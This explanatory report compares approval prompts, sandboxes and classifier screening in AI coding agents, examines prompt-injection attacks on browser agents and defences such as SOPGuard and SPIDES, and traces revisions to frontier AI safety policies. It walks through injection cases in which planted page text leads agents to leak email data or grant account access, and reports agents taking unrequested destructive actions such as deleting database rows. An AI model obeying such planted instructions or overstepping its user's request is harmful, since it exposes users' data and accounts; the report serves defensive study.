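The table below compares five agents using their makers' documentation. The sources are Anthropic's pages on Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and newer *权限* ("Permissions"), Google's *Policy engine*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, and Cursor's *Run Modes*. VS Code is Microsoft's code editor, and Cursor is a competing editor built around AI.

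| Agent | As of | Default | Sandbox | Loosest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | November 2026 | A classifier screens riskier actions | Optional | Bypass mode: no screening and almost no prompts |
| Codex | September 2026 | Works freely in a sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it | On | Full access: no sandbox or prompts |
| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | Reads freely, but asks before writing files or running commands | Optional | "Yolo": no prompts |
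| Copilot in VS Code | November 2026 | Runs common read-only commands and asks about riskier ones | Optional, in preview | "Allow all": no prompts, but any sandbox stays on |
| Cursor | October 2026 | Runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible; a classifier screens the rest | On for shell commands | "Run Everything": no sandbox, screening or prompts |

"Yolo" stands for "you only live once". Codex and Copilot use the same name for commands that remove their prompts.

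The default sandboxes give agents broad access. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one that stops Codex from writing outside the project but lets it read files anywhere on the computer. Cursor's default also allows reading outside the project, though on 1 October 2026 Cursor added an optional setting to require approval for it. A secret that an agent has read is less dangerous if the agent can't send it anywhere, but Cursor's sandbox allows connections to many sites that programmers need, including github.com, where anyone can open an account.

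Cursor and OpenAI also retired their strictest prompting policies. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users on 22 May 2026, although an empty list of allowed commands has the same effect. On 20 August OpenAI removed Codex's "untrusted" policy, which made the agent ask before running any command that changed something. Crosley found that Codex would no longer start with the old setting (*Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*). Developers can still write rules for particular commands they want checked.

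OpenAI made the Codex sandbox somewhat stricter at about the same time as Codex began prompting users for approval less often. According to Vaughan, the Linux and Windows versions had silently allowed access to a file when they could not determine whether the policy permitted it. By the end of August, they denied access in such cases, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

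### From asking every time to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox or run it with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Anthropic considered the sandbox safe but laborious, because each new ability had to be configured and anything that needed network access broke the isolation.

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview for Team customers, who had to switch it on. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. According to Anthropic, by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law. Users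 can still choose to approve actions themselves.

Anthropic announced on 22 October that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said its tests of Claude Code had helped improve auto mode in all its products, but the results it published cover only Claude Code.

Auto mode works roughly as follows.

1. Claude Code lets most reading and most edits inside the project through without screening, because developers can usually undo such edits.
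2. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
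4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate program scans incoming files and web pages and warns the agent about suspicious text. In the original version, a quick first check wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower second check reviewed the actions the first had stopped and reduced the share wrongly stopped to 0.4%, but it also let a larger number of dangerous actions through.

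Anthropic has since loosened some rules and added others. In March, auto mode blocked agents from sending code directly to a project's main branch, because that skips review by colleagues. By November, auto mode allowed this by default, but it also had many new prohibitions, such as one on disabling tests that guard a program's security.

Users can still turn on bypass mode if they accept a warning, and Anthropic tells them to use it only in an isolated environment. Even in this mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a command it recognises as deleting their whole home folder, and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. A later version added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that can remove this prompt too.

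### How people used the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. As with the prompts in Windows Vista, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse some things, though a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to run a test.

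The ways people avoided the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice means almost everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

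### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

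The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of the table follows from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also published.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous ones, raising the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. Their attention also declined during a session, and they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

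This is strong evidence that people under these conditions don't read prompts. It probably exaggerates how careless developers are at work, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

The study may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is easier to recognise than an overeager action, which looks like a reasonable step towards what the user asked for. When Anthropic tested the original classifier on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly classed them as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since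 strengthened the classifier but has not published a new figure for this test.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

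These are percentages of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind was flagged. For example, if Anthropic's systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented rates), serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic's article doesn't give the real rates. Users also chose auto mode themselves at that time, and may have used it for different work.

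Two outside organisations tested auto mode in collaboration with Anthropic or at its request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and kept others secret. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks across both sets, down from 12%. The classifier now caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic warned against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

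In the other test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
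| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, so this test can show very little about what auto mode adds. Auto-review, Codex's screening by a second model, made a larger difference. The comparison with OpenAI needs some caution because Anthropic paid for it, Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

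OpenAI's own tests gave similar results for screening in general. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though they considered many of the missed cases minor.

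### Willison's case for sandboxes

When Anthropic launched auto mode, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based defences against prompt injection are inherently unpredictable. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also pointed out that the initial rules let an agent install any package a project already listed, even if someone had tampered with it. That had happened to LiteLLM, a widely used package, the same day.

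The difference between a classifier and a sandbox matters most when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a classifier misses one attack in a hundred, and a thousand agents read a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send him their users' data. If every agent tries to follow it, about ten will succeed. A sandbox that blocks all outside connections would stop those ten too.

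After Anthropic published its test results, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an agent from following a project's instructions to fetch a harmless-looking helper program that steals data. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and hoped to be wrong, but the results made him more determined to find ways of running agents without access to anything harmful.

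Sandboxes have a different weakness. Much of an agent's useful work, such as publishing code or updating a live service, happens outside the developer's computer, so a sandbox that allows this work must give the agent access to outside systems. A sandbox that allowed access to the shared code store would not have prevented the branch deletion recorded in Anthropic's log. For such actions, someone or something has to judge what the user meant.

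### Why the prompts went

One interpretation of auto mode is that Anthropic replaced a failed control with one that works better. Another is that Anthropic replaced a firm boundary with an unreliable one because the interruptions reduced output too much.

The companies openly acknowledged that approval prompts slow work down. Anthropic reported that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans completed about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. These users had chosen auto mode, so they may have been more productive already, and more changes do not necessarily mean better software. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories, reported that Claude now worked nine times longer between interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues described "large productivity costs" from approvals and wrote that a team of agents cannot stop every few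 minutes to wait for permission.

These statements are fairly good evidence of commercial pressure, because the companies are selling faster work. None of the statements mentions losing customers to a rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all introduced screening between late March and the end of May 2026, and they may have been responding to one another or to the same complaints from users.

Cursor also pushed existing users towards the new setting. Its prompts included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" that was already ticked, and clicking "Run" changed the user's general setting. In mid-2026 Boudreaux, a customer who had chosen a stricter mode, complained about this in *Run mode not respected*. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and conceded that it had not made the user's consent clear enough. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the feature as "not a security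 boundary", the same phrase Microsoft used for Windows prompts after it reduced them.

The prompts were not a firm boundary for most users to begin with. People who approved nearly everything, or who had switched to bypass mode, are very likely safer with a classifier. For someone who reads every command carefully, Anthropic admitted that auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems, and some of the customers it features do this. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

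Anthropic's tests compare auto mode with prompts and with no protection, but not with a sandbox that is on by default. Claude Code already had a sandbox, but users or administrators have to switch it on. OpenAI's experience suggests that a default sandbox need not interrupt people much. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 ran within the sandbox without needing approval. Auto-review handled the other 720 and referred three of them to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews a request to leave the sandbox but keeps the same limits on files and the network. Codex therefore removed most interruptions while keeping its fixed boundary. Anthropic could also have combined automatic review with a sandbox by default, though its users would have had more to configure.

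## AI agents in web browsers

A *browser agent* reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites on its user's behalf. It usually works in a browser where the user is already logged in, so it can reach her email, her bank and the shops that hold her card number. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading data on another, but it does not stop the agent, because the browser treats the agent's clicks and typing much like the user's own.

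### How an agent carries data between sites

People move data between sites by hand, for example by copying an account number from a bank's page into a tax form. The same-origin policy allows this because a person chose to do it. An agent can copy data the same way, but text on the pages it reads can influence what it copies and where it puts it.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to look up a hotel booking in her webmail and then post a question about the hotel on a travel forum.

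1. The agent opens the email. The booking number and her phone number enter its *interaction history*, the record of requests, pages and actions that the model reads before each step.
2. The agent opens the forum, where a stranger has left a comment, worded like a house rule, asking for booking details in every post.
3. The agent takes this for part of its task and types the details into the reply box.
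4. The forum publishes them.

The agent followed instructions in a stranger's forum comment and read the user's email, using her access to both sites. A script on the forum could not have read her email.

The comment is a *prompt injection*, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, with some success, but attackers keep finding new wordings that work.

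An agent can also take actions its user never requested, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, gave agents a harmless task, such as summarising a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on the page said the work could not proceed until someone cleared an access review on another site. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agent went to the other site and completed the request, either giving an outside program access to the user's account or registering an address to receive the account's billing events. When the note was replaced with a harmless one, the agent did this in none of 92 runs.

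The secret tokens that websites use against cross-site request forgery do not stop these attacks, because the agent opens the site's genuine form and submits it with the token inside. When one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page still succeeded. Hossen also tried a check at the receiving site that compared each request with what the user had asked for, and it stopped all 70 attacks it was tested on. To use such a check, real websites would need a way to find out what the agent's user asked for. The test used a simple open-source agent on Hossen's own server, and a commercial browser might have stopped to ask the user.

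### Seven browsers in early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how the agents in seven commercial browsers handled the boundary between sites. In late January and early February 2026, they embedded a test page from one domain in a test page from another and asked each agent what it could see. They tested OpenAI's Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets ChatGPT act on pages.

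| Browser and agent | Reads embedded pages from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads passwords shown as dots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
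| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can both read across origins and write, and an attacker needs both abilities. On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that an outer page could steal text from a page embedded in it, and that the embedded page could steal text from the outer one. The second attack is the more realistic danger because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them, while a webmail page may well contain another company's ad.

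Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not get the attack to work on the other three agents, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini, which refused to follow instructions in the page. One cited its "security protocols". But the researchers used only a simple injection, and a refusal that depends on a model's training may fail against a more sophisticated one. Failure would be especially dangerous in Claude for Chrome, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension with access to every site. At the researchers' request, it ran JavaScript inside an embedded page from another origin, which the same-origin policy exists to prevent.

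Agents with long-term memory can also repeat false information long after they first read it. If a user visits a fake bank site, the agent may recognise the fraud at the time but still store the false phone number, then give it to her weeks later when she asks how to call her bank. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found agents mixing up facts from different sites in this way, though they did not test the bank example.

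Mozilla limited Firefox's agent most strictly. When a user presses the "Summarize page" button, Firefox sends the model the text of the outer page, with no indication that it contains embedded pages. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, noted that Firefox was the least risky browser and also the least capable.

Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully to the findings, while Anthropic and Mozilla did not reply. According to the university, Perplexity declined the report. OpenAI also declined it, because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection has some force, because in the basic test of whether agents obey a page, the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page said. Getting an agent to obey a page that way is much easier than diverting it from another task. The paper recommended that people avoid such browsers for now, while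 Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised only caution on their website.

By January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits had attacked several agentic browsers, which it did not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes a page that made an agent log its user in to the attacker's account, where the user might type private information. In another attack, a direct message on Instagram caused the agent to leak the user's contacts when the user asked for a summary of her messages. That theft could take place entirely within Instagram, so a rule about origins would not necessarily have prevented it.

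### How often agents leak data

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test, using a benchmark of imitation websites so that no real person's data was at risk. Ten kinds of site, including banks, airlines, webmail and pharmacies, held private information. Five other kinds, which imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, could publish or collect it. In each run, the agent first did an ordinary task on a private site, such as handling an order, and then did another task on a site where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal what the agent had seen. This was a harder test than Roesner and Kohlbrenner's because the user never asked the agent to obey the page.

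Wang and colleagues published a leak rate for each of the 50 pairs of sites. The averages below are calculated from the rates for attacks written by people. The averages for the first four browsers are approximate because a few of their rates are illegible.

| Browser | Model | Runs in which data leaked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeeAct (research system) | GPT-5.4 | about 94% |
| VisualWebArena (research system) | GPT-5.4 | about 70% |
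| Perplexity Comet | GPT-5.4 | about 64% |
| BrowserOS (open source) | GPT-5.4 | about 57% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 66% |

The figures for Comet and Atlas come from only three runs per pair, because someone had to operate those browsers by hand. They are enough to show that leaks were common, but not to rank the two products. Comet's average stayed between 61% and 67% with models from three different companies. The benchmark counted a leak only if the agent published exactly the data the attacker wanted, so it missed partial leaks.

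Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker controlled more of the page. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 98% of runs to the imitation Google Forms, where the attacker had written the whole form. The rate was 20% on the imitation Reddit, where the attacker could only post. The Reddit rate rose to about 54% when another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, learning from each failure.

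Wang and colleagues ran tests without an attacker only on BrowserOS, and the results depended entirely on how the sites were arranged. When the private page was embedded in the public one and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, private data crossed to the public site in 100% of runs. When the agent visited the two sites separately, this never happened. The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent was doing more or less what the user had asked, and few real sites with private data allow other sites to embed them.

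Software that scans pages for planted instructions did not solve the problem. WebSentinel, one of five such detectors tested, missed almost no attacks but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe, another of the five, missed 41% to 64% of the attacks.

### Labelling data by origin

Wang and colleagues then added a defence called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises that text or calculates something from it, the result inherits the label. When the agent tries to type the result into another page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer.

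In the hotel example, the booking number carries the webmail site's label. When the agent tries to type it into the forum, the woman sees a warning that names both sites, because their origins differ.

The difficult step is tracing new text to the earlier pages it came from. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model for this, because labeling everything with every site the agent had visited would cause constant interruptions. GPT-5.4 traced sources accurately even with ten sites in its history, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less reliable. An attacker can also try to mislead the model about the sources. Such attacks raised the leak rate slightly, though they took many more attempts.

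SOPGuard cut violations on the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer (at the low end, the average rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds), and the extra model use cost money. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks did not change measurably.

The zero result, however, depends on Wang and colleagues counting any transfer the user approves as authorised, just as if she had copied and pasted the text herself. By that definition, a user who clicks "Approve" without reading has authorised the leak, and approval fatigue makes such clicks more likely as warnings accumulate, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

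Many of the interruptions would be unnecessary, because people want agents for work that spans several sites. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data from one origin to another. Trail of Bits had proposed a stricter rule than SOPGuard's, under which an agent that has read pages from two or more origins can make no further requests. Taken literally, that rule would prevent much of the work these browsers are sold to do.

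Zverev and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, also argue that origins are the wrong thing to check. A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card, all from one origin. SOPGuard would not object if a planted review persuaded the agent to buy something or to post the customer's address in a public review on the same site. In their tests, between 53% and 73% of attacks got past SOPGuard. (They assumed that the attacker controls the model's output completely as soon as it reads his text, so these are worst-case figures, not forecasts.)

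Their alternative, SPIDES, requires trusted websites to mark which parts of each page are private and which come from outsiders. It then hides those parts from the agent behind placeholders. A separate model that cannot act can read and summarise the hidden text. If the agent needs to see the text directly, SPIDES restricts what the agent may do afterwards without the user's approval. In testing, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model.

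This protection interrupts users more often. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about two requests with SOPGuard and about eighteen with SPIDES, far more than people tolerated in Microsoft's Windows 7 trial. Nearly all of the requests would be harmless. If one transfer in a thousand were an attack (an invented rate), clicking "Approve" would be correct 999 times for each time it harmed the user. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always recognises the bad request, and nobody has yet measured how real people respond to either system.

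### Google's Agent Origin Sets

Google tried to leave fewer decisions to the user. In December 2025, before Google's agent could act in ordinary users' browsers, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described a design called *Agent Origin Sets*. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of sites: *read-only* origins, whose pages the agent may read, and *read-writable* origins, where it may also click and type. The agent cannot use any other site unless the user shares a page from it.

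Suppose a man asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and his supermarket's site goes on the read-writable list. His bank is on neither list, so a malicious comment planted under the recipe cannot send the agent there. The comment also cannot make the agent type his home address, which is saved in his supermarket account, into the recipe site's comment box. Chrome also hides from the agent embedded content that comes from unrelated origins, including most advertisements.

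A *gating function* decides which sites belong on the lists. When the agent proposes a new site, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant to the task. This model never receives the contents of web pages, so a comment planted on a page cannot reach it directly. A similar model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action. The arrangement resembles Claude Code's auto mode.

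The lists are a firmer boundary than a model's training, because Chrome can block data from unlisted sites. But a model still determines what is relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how well that judgement would withstand an attacker.

Parker also admitted that Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, because the right balance was hard to find before seeing how people used the agent. This removes much of the protection in the recipe example. With a single list, the recipe site presumably has to be writable for the agent to use it at all, so the agent could enter the man's address in the site's comment box.

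It is not clear whether Google has since added the other list. About two months after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read embedded pages from other origins, but they were asking it for summaries, which may not go through the same checks as actions. Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post on Google's business blog, that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not mention separate lists for reading and writing.

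Google leaves the riskiest steps to the user. According to Parker, the agent asks before it opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to stop before it buys something or sends a message. Berschadski described similar checks in August, so Google had not publicly dropped them by then.

### From Comet to ChatGPT in Chrome

Four companies released browser agents within about seven months. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025, and Anthropic began a limited trial of Claude for Chrome in August. Also in August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Comet in which a comment on a public web page led Comet's agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's email and post it in reply. OpenAI launched Atlas for the Mac on 21 October. In late January 2026, Google gave Gemini the ability to click and type in Chrome, under the name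 *auto browse*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noticed the change because Gemini could not enter text in their earlier experiments.

The companies handled sensitive sites in different ways. Anthropic blocked Claude from banking sites, Google's agent asked for confirmation, and OpenAI's agent paused until the user was watching.

OpenAI started with the clearest list of forbidden actions. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it said that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. The release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, added that the agent could not access saved passwords or autofill data. Users could also run the agent logged out of all their accounts. OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

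OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advertised the app as more capable, with multiple tabs, downloads and help with logging in to accounts. 9to5Mac also listed autofill, password management and extensions as features of the app's browser, but a browser can offer these to its user without letting the agent use them. Atlas also let its human users install extensions.

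Downloads are the clearest example of an action that OpenAI first blocked and later allowed. OpenAI updated its Chrome extension in October 2026. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can now download files, fill in forms and send messages in the user's open tabs. The ordinary Chat mode can only read those tabs.

The agent can also see more across sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found that Atlas's agent could not read other tabs, but *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (Moon, 2026) reports that the updated extension can compare information from several of them. In OpenAI's demonstration, ChatGPT went through sofa listings in different tabs and picked the best ones using information it had about the user. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that ChatGPT can fill in forms with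 details from the user's past chats and connected services. SOPGuard would interrupt this kind of transfer, which OpenAI is selling as a convenience.

Roesner told the University of Washington that "companies are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure". She had discussed the findings with Google, Microsoft and Brave, so her opinion is well informed, but she is still an outsider describing their motives. In its announcements, OpenAI writes about usefulness and does not mention rivals. The browsers launched close together, which fits her explanation, but this could also have happened because the models they were built on became good enough at about the same time.

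Some browser makers gave their agents less access. In the February tests, Microsoft's Copilot could read tabs from different sites but could not act on them, and Firefox's agent could do neither. Mozilla had been similarly cautious about cross-site requests in 2008.

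## AI companies' published limits on capabilities

Approval prompts, sandboxes and lists of permitted sites limit what an agent can do in one product. Some AI companies also publish company-wide policies on when they must add safeguards to a model, hold back its release or stop training it. METR, a group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had such a policy by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

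A typical policy defines a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. The company writes the policy, can revise it, and judges whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic adopted the first of these policies in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

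Anthropic promised to test its models whenever their *effective compute*, the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. If it shows no warning signs at 99 units, the next test comes at 396, still below 600. If the tests triggered before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

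Under this policy, Anthropic could lower a model's level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic said it ruled this out to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic reversed its position on competitors in the second edition, from October 2024. In a footnote, it wrote that if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not mention the footnote in its list of the edition's most notable changes.

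OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for the first time since December 2023. The revised framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The requirement for stronger safeguards is weak because the least careful developer sets the minimum, and if that developer has none, almost any safeguard would satisfy the requirement.

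Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar clause by February 2025. The company presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause. The July 2026 revision separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

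- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when competition would put the most pressure on Anthropic. The company did write that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

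### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

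Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

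This is unusually direct evidence that competition loosened a commitment, because the people who made the decision named their rivals as a reason. However, they described a safety risk and did not mention lost revenue. Anthropic also acted early, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" and that the ASL-3 safeguards had come at a reasonable cost.

The main criticism was that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw it this way, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but the 2023 text gave readers little reason to expect that ordinary competition would end the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* said its authors first reacted rather negatively, but stressed that Anthropic was not lowering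 any safeguard already in use.

### Other revisions since 2023

Companies have both loosened and tightened their policies. The table draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's changelogs and on announcements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025).

| Date | Company | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests at least every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
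| March 2025 | Anthropic | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological risks moved to a lower category | Written reports on whether safeguards are sufficient |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | ASL-3 safeguards switched on |
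| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | | A more detailed process for assessing risk |
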